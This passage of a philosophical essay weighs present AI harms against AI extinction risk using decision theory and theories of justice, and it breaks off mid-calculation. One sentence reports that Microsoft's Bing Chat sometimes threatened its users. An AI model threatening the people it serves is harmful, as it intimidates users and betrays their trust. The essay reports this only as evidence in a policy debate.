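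Research on climate policy suggests how much difference the attitude to uncertainty can make. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) compared policies that maximise expected value with policies that limit regret across many possible futures. Limiting regret led to faster cuts in emissions, and the most robust policy ended net emissions by 2050. But the comparison relied on models of how emissions affect the climate and the economy, and nobody has comparable models of how a safety programme affects the chance of extinction from AI.

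The philosopher Stephen Gardiner has given one of the clearest accounts of when precaution makes sense. In an article on climate change, Gardiner (2004) proposes using maximin only under conditions taken from the political philosopher John Rawls. A later version includes a fourth condition:

1. The decision-makers have no reliable probabilities.
2. They care relatively little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
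3. The other options could have unacceptable results.
4. The threats are realistic.

Extinction is clearly an unacceptable result, and the epistemic argument includes the claim that there are no reliable probabilities. Whether extinction from AI is a realistic threat is more open to dispute. According to Hopster, scholars agree that precaution applies only to realistic possibilities, though they disagree about almost everything else to do with it. The philosopher David Resnik thinks a threat can be plausible without a known probability, for instance because it fits with established science or resembles something that has happened before. Many people think extinction from AI is plausible in this sense, partly because humans have wiped out other species, but those who compare it to an alien invasion presumably disagree.

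Condition 2 is the hardest to meet. For climate change, Gardiner relies on an estimate that stabilising emissions would cost about 2% of world production. To show how small that is, the economist Thomas Schelling calculated that Americans would double their income per head in 2062 instead of 2060. No such estimate exists for slowing down AI, and slowing it down could delay medicines that would save many lives. In the funder's case, choosing B would allow 1,000 deaths that A would have prevented, and the people in danger would not consider that a small loss.

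Programme B also lacks the guarantee that makes Gardiner's rule attractive. In his everyday example, a person pays a modest sum for insurance to make sure of avoiding ruin. B leaves 99.999% of the risk in place, so extinction remains possible whichever programme the funder chooses. His conditions would better fit a measure that removed the danger altogether, such as a worldwide ban on the most powerful systems, if everyone obeyed it.

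### When precaution counts against restrictions

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that a strong precautionary principle is paralysing. If governments must act against every possible danger, however speculative, they must also avoid almost all regulation, since it could itself be dangerous.

The cautious choice can be to do nothing, as in a case described by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. A lake appears to be dying. Adding iron acetate might save it but would harm animals that drink the water. Hansson scores the lake's death as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5.

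| | The chemical saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Under maximin, we should do nothing, because the worst outcome is then −12 instead of −17. Under minimax regret, we should add the chemical, because the maximum regret is then 5 instead of 7. Hansson thinks maximin gives the truly precautionary answer, but *There is no core to precaution* denies that any single rule can capture what people mean by caution.

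Defenders of precaution reply that Sunstein is attacking a principle few people hold. Most versions apply only to severe dangers, and the dangers of acting and of not acting are rarely equal. Using less asbestos, for example, was never likely to cause a disaster as bad as the lung disease it prevented.

AI may be a harder case than asbestos. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions could backfire, restricting AI and leaving it alone could both end in extinction. The two policies then have the same worst case, so maximin gives no reason to prefer one. Precaution can be a reason to take an unknown risk seriously, but to choose between these policies a government would still have to judge which was more likely to lead to disaster.

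### Cluelessness

The calculations so far have assumed that B lowers the risk. If B might equally raise it, A does much better. Suppose p is between 0 and 5% and B could either remove or add one part in 100,000 of the risk. B could then prevent or cause up to 4,100 deaths in expectation. The maximum regret from choosing B rises to 5,100, while the maximum regret from choosing A is still 3,100, so minimax regret now favours A. It would favour A even if B's possible harm were only a little over half its possible benefit.

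Philosophers call this kind of doubt about the overall effects of an action "cluelessness". In *Cluelessness*, Greaves distinguishes a simple form from a complex one. Helping an old woman across the road is an example of the simple form. It slightly changes the timing of other people's journeys, which affects which children they conceive, and one of those children could become a dictator. But we have no more reason to expect that result from helping her than from refusing, so the possibilities cancel out when we calculate expected value.

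Complex cluelessness arises when there are real reasons to think an action's long-run effects would be better than those of the alternative, real reasons to think they would be worse, and no clear way to weigh them. Restricting AI development seems to be an example. It could give researchers time to make AI safe, or it could let less careful developers take the lead. A defender of the epistemic argument can say that nobody knows which effect is larger.

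But the same doubt applies to programmes that help people now. Greaves's main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that gives out insecticide-treated bednets. Preventing children's deaths affects the size of the population, because the survivors may have children and because parents may choose to have fewer if they expect more to survive. A larger population might strain the environment or produce more inventions. These effects could add up to far more than the benefit to the children saved, and Greaves doesn't think anyone can say with confidence whether they are good or bad overall.

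The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 on an average treat for a seriously ill child, while the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2018 that the Against Malaria Foundation, which supplies bednets, could save a young child's life for about $4,500. Mogensen argues that a donor who cares equally about everyone, now and in the future, and follows maximality still need not prefer the bednets, because a tiny difference in the effect on extinction risk could outweigh everything else.

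Programme A could also have such effects. Audits of welfare and policing systems might train inspectors who could later examine much more powerful AI. They might also increase public trust in AI, leading companies to deploy dangerous systems sooner. If audits could change the probability of extinction by one in 4 million in either direction, A's total effect could range from preventing 3,050 deaths to causing 1,050. A funder who also counted future generations would have to worry about much smaller changes in probability.

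So even if investigators can establish present harms, as premise 2 of the epistemic argument says, it doesn't follow that anyone knows the full effects of reducing them. A defender could reply that A is a case of simple cluelessness, because nobody has a good reason to expect audits to change extinction risk in one direction more than the other. That is more plausible for audits than for a ban on AI research, where people on both sides have detailed arguments. But bednets probably also seemed like a simple case until someone considered their effects on population. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that the problem is worse than Greaves believes.

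The better reply is that an effect must be plausible before it can decide a choice. Mogensen accepts that he can't prove a rational person's range of probabilities must be wide enough to support his conclusion, and he appeals to intuition instead. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* objects that the range of plausible probabilities has no sharp boundary, so the most extreme ones shouldn't be able to overturn a choice on their own. This reply prevents far-fetched side effects from deciding the choice against A, and it also makes it harder to reject B merely because someone can imagine it backfiring.

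Someone who defends A on grounds of justice can avoid the problem by arguing that the police owe compensation for a wrongful arrest regardless of its distant effects.

### Reasons that citizens can reject

The epistemic argument is strongest as an argument about what a government may do to people. Narayanan and Kapoor write that a state should not limit people's freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". Philosophers call this kind of requirement public justification. It doesn't depend on extinction being improbable, and can be set out as follows:

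1. A state may impose costly restrictions only for reasons it can justify to all reasonable citizens.
2. Reasonable citizens can reject every existing estimate of the probability of extinction from AI.

Therefore a state may not impose costly restrictions because of such an estimate.

Their example is a law against releasing open AI models, which anyone can download and modify. Such a law would place a heavy burden on the people and companies that benefit from open models, and little on anyone else. If those bearing the burden asked why, the government would have to cite a probability that its own advisers could not explain.

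The argument doesn't apply to everything that programme B might fund. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to academic forecasting, and they accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. They also say that forecasts need less justification when a policy's stakes are lower. A charitable foundation coerces nobody when it pays for research on controlling AI. Government research grants come from taxes, but governments fund a lot of research on questions that experts disagree about. Requiring a licence to train a large model is far more coercive and would need much stronger reasons.

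Narayanan and Kapoor also place the burden of proof on the people who want restrictions. They say little about why forecasts might be too low, because the people asking governments to restrict freedom rely on high estimates. The Wingspread Statement, a 1998 version of the precautionary principle, instead places the burden on the people who want to carry out a risky activity.

It isn't obvious which side should bear the burden of proof for AI. Most liberals accept that a state may restrict freedom to prevent people from harming others. Some philosophers extend this to harms of unknown probability, if the harms are severe and scientifically plausible. If a company builds a system that might kill everyone, its neighbours might reasonably object that nobody asked for their consent. They bear the danger while the company keeps most of the profit. A government that lets the company go ahead has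 to justify that decision to them as well.

A government could also defend some restrictions without relying on a particular estimate of the probability. It could say that informed people disagree widely and that nobody has shown the probability to be below 1%. A citizen would find this harder to reject than a claim that the probability is 10%. But the government would still have to show that the restrictions would probably reduce the risk, and Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute that they would.

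A very strict standard of proof could also block action on present harms. Jacob Helberg, then an adviser at a Stanford University centre, dismissed efforts to regulate discrimination by AI, saying there "hasn't been massive evidence" of it. People who put present harms first would answer with evidence such as the COMPAS investigation. But if a law needs reasons that no reasonable critic could reject, they may struggle to justify protections against kinds of bias that are hard to measure.

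### Policies that help even if the risk is negligible

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments address extinction risk with policies that suit a range of estimates and are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". Some supporters of minimax regret give similar advice about the environment, recommending "dual purpose" measures such as climate policies that also reduce local pollution.

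These policies are most attractive when they don't reduce present benefits. A third programme might prevent 1,000 deaths from present harms, as A does, and also remove a little extinction risk. It would be better than A at every value of p above 0, so the funder could choose it over A without estimating p.

Most real choices probably involve some sacrifice. If the third programme prevented only 900 deaths from present harms but removed half as much extinction risk as B, it would beat A only if p were above about 0.24%, so the funder would again need a view about the probability. A policy that is "helpful even if the risk is negligible" is better than doing nothing, but the funder needs to know whether it is better than A.

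The test is also biased, because it rejects any policy that would be a mistake if p were 0, however valuable it would be if p were 5%. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay agreed with their test but asked why governments shouldn't also make sure their policies are helpful if the risk is high. A modest reporting rule might pass the original test and still be far too weak for a serious danger.

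### Evidence first, or rules that produce evidence

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a safety bill for the most advanced AI models, and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Members of Congress had written to him that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. The same year, Narayanan and sixteen other researchers argued that any "highly committal" policy should be based on risks that meet a high standard of evidence.

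Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that demanding evidence before making rules can prevent people from getting that evidence. Companies hold much of the relevant information and have reasons to keep it private. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what had gone wrong, so outside researchers could learn little from the incident. Lawyers also advise companies to avoid writing down dangers, because opponents could use those records against them in court.

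Casper and colleagues divide regulation into two kinds. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient limits what food companies may sell. Process rules govern how developers go about their work, as nutrition labelling rules do for food companies. They accept that a lack of evidence can be a good reason to delay substantive rules, but think it is a reason to introduce process rules sooner. They list fifteen aims for process rules, including registering advanced models, reporting serious incidents, having outsiders assess the risks and protecting whistleblowers. By their count, as of February 2025 Britain and the United States had each fully achieved only one aim, creating a government institute to study AI.

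They also warn that the existing evidence is a biased sample. Researchers study what is easy to measure. Developers can train a language model not to insult an ethnic group, but it may still associate the group with worse qualities in ways that are harder to detect. Most AI researchers also come from a few countries and may overlook problems elsewhere, such as caste discrimination in India. Both examples are present harms, so people who put present harms first have their own reasons to want rules that produce evidence.

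Casper and colleagues point out that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies called for more research in order to delay regulation. Some people who ask for evidence about AI may have the same motive, and five of the seventeen researchers had industry ties that the original article did not disclose. But studies of smokers eventually showed how dangerous cigarettes were, and even if some people want to delay AI regulation, it doesn't follow that the evidence about extinction from AI will turn out the same way.

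Process rules have drawbacks too. Small developers may struggle with the paperwork, and governments may later use the information they collect to justify stricter rules. Casper and colleagues answer that the largest companies have already promised to do much of what the proposed rules would require, and that a democracy shouldn't avoid information just because it might change people's minds.

The two sides are closer on process rules than the argument over "evidence-based policy" suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to become more responsive to evidence, and the seventeen researchers also called for incident reporting and monitoring. The two sides disagree mainly about costly restrictions that a government would have to impose before the evidence was available. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this difficulty at the start of their essay, writing that by the time there is concrete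 evidence of an existential risk, "it may be too late".

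## Which principles of justice would give present harms priority?

The justice argument for putting present harms first is that people AI has already harmed have a stronger claim to help, however probable extinction is. Very few moral claims hold whatever else is at stake, so the strength of this one depends heavily on which principle of justice supports it, and advocates seldom name the principle.

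### What advocates say

The best-known remark came from Margaret Mitchell, who once oversaw research on ethical AI at Google and co-wrote a paper cited in the open letter of March 2023. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Her point is that only some people are in a position to let present harms wait, and it doesn't depend on extinction being unlikely.

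*Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, by Belshaw, quotes a similar complaint from Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal. Whittaker worried that people who talk about existential risk are implicitly asking everyone to wait until "the people who are most privileged now" are in danger too. Whittaker thinks AI already threatens low-wage workers, Black people, women and disabled people, among others.

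In *Unmasking AI*, Joy Buolamwini (2023), a computer scientist who found racial and gender bias in commercial AI services, calls the people such systems harm or exclude the "excoded". She also thinks they should help decide what happens next, and WHYY's *If you have a face, you have a place in the conversation* takes its title from her slogan to that effect.

Other critics combine justice with different reasons. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna list wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography as the real threat from AI. They call its potential to wipe out humanity "imagined", so their case rests at least partly on the risk being low. Lennard (2026) makes the distraction claim in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms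 of AI*, writing that talk of existential risk is "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with known harms.

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, object to building artificial general intelligence at all. They trace the project to a group of movements they call TESCREAL. The acronym covers transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority), among others. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, they argue that these ideas grew out of twentieth-century eugenics. They think the movement has kept the eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes, builds systems that harm marginalised groups and uses the language of safety "to evade accountability".

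Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether the label is informative. Even if it is, where a belief came from is weak evidence about whether AI could kill everyone. Gebru and Torres's practical advice is also more compatible with preventing extinction than their paper's tone suggests. They urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks, with safety protocols developed for each, instead of a single system that supposedly knows everything. If every company took that advice, much of the extinction risk would disappear as well.

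In October 2026, after winning a Right Livelihood Award, Gebru accused AI executives of lobbying for self-regulation so that nobody could hold them "liable through existing laws", according to Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026). Karthikeyan and Boudourides also stress accountability. They call for "ethical prioritization and temporal ordering" and for redress from the institutions responsible. They come closer than most to stating a principle, but they don't say how much priority the victims should have or what could outweigh it.

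Any account of the principles behind these statements is therefore a reconstruction, and the people who made them might reject parts of it. Five ideas from moral and political philosophy fit the statements reasonably well: that people must repair the harm they do before they do good elsewhere, that the worse off count for more, that nobody may trade rights for a larger total benefit, that many tiny risks do not outweigh one grave claim, and that the people affected must have a say.

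### How strong a priority can be

The political philosopher John Rawls used the word "lexical" for the strongest kind of priority. A dictionary lists every word that begins with A before any word that begins with B, whatever letters follow. Under lexical priority, society must meet one kind of claim in full before another kind counts at all. If the claims of people AI has harmed had lexical priority over extinction risk, the funder would have to choose programme A even if programme B could remove the whole risk.

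Weighted priority only multiplies A's benefits by a number, w, so the break-even probability becomes w × A ÷ (N × f). If B removes a thousandth of the risk, a weight of 10 raises the break-even probability from 0.012% to 0.12%. If the probability of extinction were 1%, A's benefits would need a weight of about 82 to outweigh B's. At 10%, the weight would have to be about 820.

So a weighted principle cannot justify giving present harms priority "whatever the probability" of extinction. However large the weight, B is the better choice if extinction is probable enough, unless B removes so little of the risk that A would still be better. Anyone who holds a weighted principle therefore still has to debate the forecasts.

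### Repairing harm before doing good

A driver who injures a pedestrian owes that pedestrian compensation. Giving the money to a hospital would not settle the debt, even if the hospital did more good with it. Philosophers now call this corrective justice. It corrects a wrong between two people, and Aristotle distinguished it from the fair distribution of goods across a society.

Thomas Pogge made the difference between harming people and failing to help them central to the debate on global poverty. He argued in *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002) that rich countries actively harm the poor by upholding unjust international rules, including one that lets whoever seizes power in a country sell its oil. Most people in rich countries think of poverty abroad as something they could do more to relieve, but if Pogge is right, they owe the poor reform and compensation, which is a stricter duty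 than charity. An advocate of putting present AI harms first could likewise argue that a company harms people, and so owes them reform and compensation, when it exploits data workers or sells police a face-matching program it knows to be unreliable.

The argument for priority would then go like this:

1. People who are harming others must stop, and repair the damage, before they confer benefits on anyone else.
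2. Some companies and public bodies are harming people with faulty AI systems.
3. Spending money to reduce extinction risk confers a benefit.

Therefore those companies and public bodies must stop and repair the harm before they spend money on extinction risk.

This is convincing for a benefits agency that has wrongly cut off its claimants. Such an agency does little to make extinction more likely, so any money it gave to extinction research would be a gift, and it should first pay what it owes its claimants. But premise 3 is doubtful for a company that builds the most powerful models. If those models might kill people, the company has a duty to make them safe, just as a carmaker has a duty to fix faulty brakes before selling a car. The company then has two duties not to harm people. To rank them, it has to consider how bad and how likely each harm is, so the argument depends on probability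 in the case where its advocates most want to leave it out.

Corrective justice also requires much less of third parties. A charity that has harmed nobody has nothing to repair. It may choose to help victims, for example by paying for legal aid, but the principle doesn't give them priority over everyone else the charity could help. Some philosophers think people who innocently profit from a wrong owe something to its victims. That might apply to a foundation whose endowment grew because it held shares in AI companies, though presumably it would owe no more than it had gained.

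A government can owe repair itself, when its own agencies have used a faulty system, and it also runs the courts that make other wrongdoers pay. Gebru's complaint about liability concerns this second role. If courts make companies compensate the people they harm, the money comes from the companies, so it need not reduce public spending on preventing extinction. Corrective justice is therefore mostly an argument about who should pay for present harms, and only sometimes about how to divide a budget.

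The debt doesn't depend on the probability of extinction, but that doesn't mean the debtor must pay it before doing anything else. The philosopher Joel Feinberg described a hiker who, caught in a blizzard, breaks into a stranger's cabin and burns the furniture to stay alive. The hiker owes the owner for the damage but was right to break in. A company could similarly deal with an emergency first and pay compensation afterwards. Whether extinction risk is that kind of emergency depends on how probable and how close extinction is.

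A defender could insist on a lexical rule, under which the debtor must always pay first. A company with a single unpaid claim then could not spend anything on preventing a disaster until it had paid. Pogge's distinction does not require such a strict rule, because one can think that harming a person is worse than failing to prevent the same harm without thinking that every small harm is worse than every failure to prevent a great one.

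### Giving more weight to the worse off

Derek Parfit defended a different idea in a 1991 lecture, *Equality or Priority?* On what he called the Priority View, benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. Unlike an egalitarian, someone who holds this view need not think the gap between people is bad in itself. Parfit compared the worse off to people high up a mountain, who find it harder to breathe and would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down.

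The idea fits Whittaker's remarks well, since most of the people on her list already have less money or power than others. It also applies to anyone who hands out benefits, such as a charity, whether or not they have done any harm.

But the Priority View doesn't favour programme A in particular as strongly as it may seem to, because it gives no weight to what caused someone's situation. A child who will die of malaria without a bednet may be worse off than almost anyone whom an AI system has harmed, and a film star who appears in a sexual deepfake may be better off than most people in every other respect. A funder who followed the principle strictly could easily fund neither A nor B.

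Parfit's view also weights benefits, so what it recommends depends on the forecasts. Suppose the weight of a benefit rises in proportion to how badly off its recipient is. If the probability of extinction is 1% and B removes a thousandth of that risk, A's clients would have to be 82 times as badly off as the average person B protects for A to match B, and many of the people B protects are poor too. A weight of two or three would change the funder's choice only if the programmes' expected benefits were already close.

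A lexical version of priority for the worst off puts the smallest gain to the worst-off person before any gain to someone better off. Parfit did not give the worst off such absolute priority, and few people would accept it in everyday cases. A hospital that followed it would spend its whole budget slightly easing the sickest patient's pain while others died of treatable infections. Even a funder who accepted it would first have to find the worst-off people in the world, who might never have come into contact with AI.

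### Rights that sums of benefit cannot override

Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) starts from the premise that society may not take away some people's freedom just because others would gain more than those people would lose. He ranked his principles lexically, meaning that each must be satisfied before the next is considered. Equal basic liberties come first, then fair equality of opportunity, then the distribution of income and wealth, which he thought should benefit the least advantaged as much as possible.

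Several present harms fall under the higher principles. Rawls counted freedom from arbitrary arrest among the basic liberties, and hiring software that marks down women denies them a fair opportunity. On his view, police may not accept wrongful arrests from face-matching, however much money it saves. His theory also suits writers on algorithmic bias better than most theories of rights do. According to Karthikeyan and Boudourides, those writers concentrate on structural injustice and the responsibility of institutions, and Rawls's principles apply to a society's main institutions.

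For the same reason, they do not govern how a private foundation spends its money. It is also unclear whether the ranking covers extinction. Rawls put liberty ahead of economic and social advantages in societies that are already reasonably well off, and preventing everyone's death is hardly an economic advantage. Putting freedom from wrongful arrest lexically ahead of human survival therefore needs a separate argument.

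Robert Nozick disagreed with Rawls about almost everything to do with wealth, but he gave rights an even stricter role. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he treated rights as "side constraints" on what each person may do, rather than treating the prevention of rights violations as a goal. Suppose a mob will burn down part of a town unless the authorities punish someone they know to be innocent. The authorities should punish him if the goal is to minimize rights violations, but they must not if rights are side constraints.

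A constraint of this kind would forbid many present harms outright and restrict what people may do to prevent extinction. For example, a laboratory could not force people to label disturbing material for its safety research, even if the research was valuable. The constraint would apply almost regardless of the probability of extinction. But a funder who pays for programme B instead of programme A violates nobody's rights. Nozick's constraints forbid the police from making wrongful arrests without requiring bystanders to spend money stopping them.

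Nozick, the best-known defender of strict rights, did not claim that the constraints always hold. In a footnote he asked whether people may violate them to avert "catastrophic moral horror" and said he hoped largely to avoid the question. Human extinction would surely be such a horror, so he left open whether people may violate the constraints to prevent it.

### Many tiny risks against one grave claim

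Of the five principles, this one gives a charity that has caused none of the harm the strongest reason to put people being harmed now first. The intuition behind it comes from cases like this one in *Longtermism and aggregation* (Curran 2025). An unconscious man is lying on a railway track. A bystander can stop the train by pulling a lever, which will make all the passengers late. It seems she must pull it however many passengers there are, even though a large enough number of delays might add up to more harm than one death.

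T. M. Scanlon explains this in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) by arguing that we have to justify our actions to each person individually. No passenger's objection to being late is as strong as the man's objection to dying, and nobody experiences the sum of the delays. Scanlon's theory, a form of contractualism, therefore compares objections one at a time instead of adding them up.

Comparing claims one at a time can be too strict. If a doctor could save either one person from death or ten from paralysis in all four limbs, many people would think the doctor should save the ten. Alex Voorhoeve suggested that smaller claims may be added together if they are serious enough compared with the larger one. A smaller claim isn't serious enough if it would be wrong for someone to refuse to bear the smaller harm in order to spare another person the larger one. For example, it would be wrong to let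 a stranger die to avoid a headache, so no number of headaches can outweigh a death.

Curran applies this to a philanthropist called Arthur, who can pay for one of two things:

- **Treatment for ten patients.** They will certainly die without it and will almost certainly live with it.
- **AI security research.** A country of 100 million people faces a one-in-a-million risk of an AI disaster that would kill them all. The research would halve that risk.

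The research saves 50 lives in expectation, five times as many as the treatment, but it lowers each citizen's risk of death by only one in two million. Curran uses an example to test whether such a small risk counts against a near-certain death. Harry sees a child choking on the other side of a dangerous road. There is a tiny chance that a car would hit him as he crossed, but he would be wrong to let that stop him from helping. So a tiny risk of death does not count against a near-certain death, and Arthur must treat the patients.

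Curran thinks the patients should still take priority if Arthur considers who will actually die (the ex-post view) rather than how each person's prospects change (the ex-ante view). If every citizen faced a separate risk, the research would almost certainly save about 50 people, each with as strong a claim as any patient. But in an AI disaster, either the whole country dies or nobody does, so there is a 99.99995% chance that the research makes no difference to anyone. Arthur therefore cannot justify letting the patients die by telling them that he expects to save other people.

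This last step is open to challenge. Arthur could first compare the claims within each possible outcome, then allow for that outcome's probability. If the disaster is coming and the research would stop it, 100 million people have claims just as grave as the patients', so their claims outweigh the patients'. Multiplying by the probability then gives 50 lives against ten. Curran would say that Arthur still doesn't expect to save anyone. The main dispute is whether that matters so much when the possible loss is so large.

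### Whether the grave claim wins at every probability

Curran's argument is about people in the far future, but its reasoning about risk doesn't depend on when people live, so it can be applied directly to the funder's choice. Curran also answers the objection that Arthur's disaster was very unlikely to begin with. The citizens' claims are weak because the research changes their risk so little, and a donor may be unable to change even a high risk by much.

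If programme B removes a thousandth of the risk, it lowers each person's chance of death by one in 100,000 when the probability of extinction is 1%, and by one in 10,000 when it is 10%. Even if extinction were otherwise certain, the reduction would be only one in 1,000. Many people would say Harry should cross the road to save a child even at a one in 1,000 risk of death. If they are right, someone whose life programme A would save has priority at every probability of extinction. Of the five principles, this one comes closest to supporting the full claim for a funder who has done nothing wrong.

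The result changes for a measure that reduces extinction risk much more. Harry could surely refuse to cross if he had a one-in-ten chance of dying. A treaty that removed nearly all of a 10% risk of extinction would give each of 8.2 billion people a claim of about that size. So the principle could favour programme A over a single grant and still favour the treaty over everything else a government might do with the same effort.

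The principle also protects some of programme A's clients much better than others. The US Department of Transportation values a life at $11.8 million, so a one-in-100,000 reduction in the risk of death is worth $118. Someone who wrongly loses a few hundred dollars in benefits has a stronger claim than that, but perhaps not strong enough for the smaller claims to stop counting. If they do count, 8.2 billion of them would easily outweigh the claims over lost benefits. The principle gives priority to grave harms, but many present harms are moderate and affect a lot of people.

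Audits raise a further difficulty because most of the people they help don't know they are being helped. The Washington Post found eight wrongful arrests after face-matching. Even if the true number were a hundred times higher, the average American's chance of being among them would have been about one in 400,000, though some groups face a much higher risk. Judged by each person's prospects, an audit of police software might offer most Americans less than programme B does. Audits do better on the ex-post view, since over several years they would probably spare some real person a night in jail. Legal aid for people already arrested does well on both views.

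The principle has a serious drawback, which Curran sets out in a separate chapter, *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*. A volcano has a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing all ten million people in a city. The government can either protect the city or pay for treatment that will save one patient, Donald. Protecting the city would save 5,000 lives in expectation, and most people think the government should do it. But each resident's risk falls by only one in 2,000, and the government doesn't expect an eruption, so contractualism seems to require it to save Donald, which Curran agrees is "a hard bullet" to bite.

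One response is to judge whole programmes instead of single projects. A government that protects many towns from floods, earthquakes and eruptions can expect to save somebody eventually, even if it doesn't expect any single project to. Curran sees two problems with this. First, a programme with a 70% chance of saving lives seems worth having, even though it isn't nearly certain to save anyone. Second, officials could attach a useless project to a successful programme and justify the two together. Allowing nearly equal claims to add up, as Voorhoeve does, would help with the first problem.

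Curran doubts that this reasoning would rescue efforts against long-run catastrophes, because each one changes the odds so little that an impractical number would be needed. For AI, whether the principle holds at the level of whole programmes depends partly on the probability of extinction. If the probability were 0.38%, as the superforecasters estimated, a set of programmes that removed the entire risk would still have a 99.6% chance of saving nobody. If it were 80%, the same set would probably save everyone.

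### A say for the people affected

Mitchell and Buolamwini can also be read as objecting to how people decide what counts as a risk, more than to any particular decision. On that reading, their demand is one that the environmental justice movement put in writing in 1991, when delegates to a Washington summit on race and the environment adopted seventeen principles. One of these claims a right to take part "as equal partners at every level of decision-making". The delegates had in mind communities that found out about a toxic waste site after officials had approved it. A woman who learns that software has rejected her benefits claim is in a similar position.

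Bodies that set the agenda for other people, such as governments, regulators, companies that write safety standards and perhaps large foundations, have the strongest duty to give those people a say. The duty doesn't depend on the probability of extinction, because people have a right to a say in decisions about any risk, small or large. DAIR quotes the scholar Ethan Zuckerman, who thinks that if "justice, equity and representation" governed the conversation about AI, people would pay more attention to whom the systems include and exclude.

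Zuckerman is predicting what people would choose, and may be right. But a fair procedure gives priority to present harms only if the people taking part vote for it. Extinction would affect everyone alive, so everyone would be entitled to a say, and many of the people AI has already harmed may also fear extinction. An advocate who believes in this principle has to accept the result either way.

Giving people a say could also mean respecting how much risk they are willing to run. Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, considers the argument that when a choice affects someone else, we should defer to that person's attitude to risk, or be cautious if we don't know it. Some philosophers have used this argument to conclude that caution counts against preventing extinction, because humanity's survival would bring serious risks for the people who came later.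 Since one might also expect caution to favour preventing extinction, deferring to the people affected doesn't reliably put either problem first.

### Which principles support the full claim

| Principle | Kind of priority | Does it hold whatever the probability of extinction? | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair harm before doing good | Heavily weighted, or lexical in a strict form | The debt does; its place in the queue does only in the strict form | People and bodies that did the harm |
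| The worse off count for more | Weighted | No | Anyone who hands out benefits |
| Rights override sums of benefit | Lexical over economic gains (Rawls); a limit on conduct (Nozick) | Possibly, but neither philosopher says so for extinction | A society's institutions (Rawls); everyone, as a limit on what they do (Nozick) |
| Tiny risks do not outweigh a grave claim | Lexical over claims that are too small to count | Yes for a programme that changes the risk very little; no for one that changes it a lot | Anyone choosing whom to help |
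| The people affected must have a say | None until they decide | The right to a say does | Bodies that set the agenda |

A company that owes compensation and a charity choosing its next project therefore need different arguments. The charity doesn't owe that compensation, and its freedom to choose doesn't excuse the company from paying. An advocate who thinks both should put present harms first, however probable extinction is, needs either two principles or a single lexical one, which would give present harms absolute priority and which almost nobody has defended.

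Most advocates could accept weaker claims: that victims have a claim on whoever harmed them, that a funder should give extra weight to the worst off, and that both the funder and those who caused the harm should listen to the people affected before deciding. None of these rules out spending money on extinction risk. In *Longtermist political philosophy*, Barrett and Schmidt find that the conflict between concern for the far future and justice, equality and democracy is less obvious than it first seems, and that some political values might support that concern.

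## Does the priority hold if a catastrophe would also kill the worst off?

The main objection to the justice ground is that extinction would also kill marginalised people, including the data workers, the claimants whose benefits an agency wrongly stopped and the people police arrested after a false match. Nobody would be left to make amends for what was done to them.

A defender can answer that these people might still choose programme A. If the probability of extinction is 3% and programme B removes a hundred-thousandth of it, B lowers each person's risk of death by about one in 3.3 million. A man in jail because of a software error would surely rather have a lawyer. But A reaches few people, and many more are just as poor or excluded. They get nothing from A and a slightly lower risk of death from B, so a funder who cares about the worst off has to count them too.

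### Who suffers most in disasters

Extinction would kill rich and poor alike, but smaller disasters usually kill the poor at higher rates. PreventionWeb's *Poverty & Death* reports that natural hazards killed 1.35 million people between 1996 and 2015, the overwhelming majority of them in low- and middle-income countries. The poorest countries had the most deaths per disaster and per head of population.

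Economic losses follow a similar pattern. In 2023 disasters cost North America $69.57 billion, the most of any region, but only 0.23% of its GDP. The island region of Micronesia lost $4.3 billion, or 46.1% of its GDP, according to Global Issues' *Real cost of disasters is 10 times higher than previously thought* (2025). Poor people more often live in exposed places, and few have insurance. Their governments may also be less able to warn them. UNDRR, the United Nations office for disaster risk, reports that death rates are six times lower in countries with comprehensive early-warning systems.

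All of this evidence comes from natural hazards, and AI might cause a different kind of disaster. An engineered pandemic would probably kill more people where hospitals are scarce. A failure of power grids and payment systems might do more damage in rich countries at first, and a herder who uses neither could survive it. The evidence makes it likely that the worst off would suffer most in a catastrophe that left survivors.

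### Counting the worst off on both sides

Suppose the funder accepts the 3% risk that the median AI expert gave in the 2022 tournament, and B removes a hundred-thousandth of that risk. B then prevents 2,460 deaths in expectation and A prevents 1,000. A funder who gives extra weight to the worst off might think that multiplying A's benefits by 2.5 is enough to put A ahead.

That would be a mistake, because some of the people B protects are equally badly off and deserve the same weight. Let s be the share of humanity who are as badly off as A's beneficiaries, and let w be the weight on benefits to anyone in that position. A wins only if

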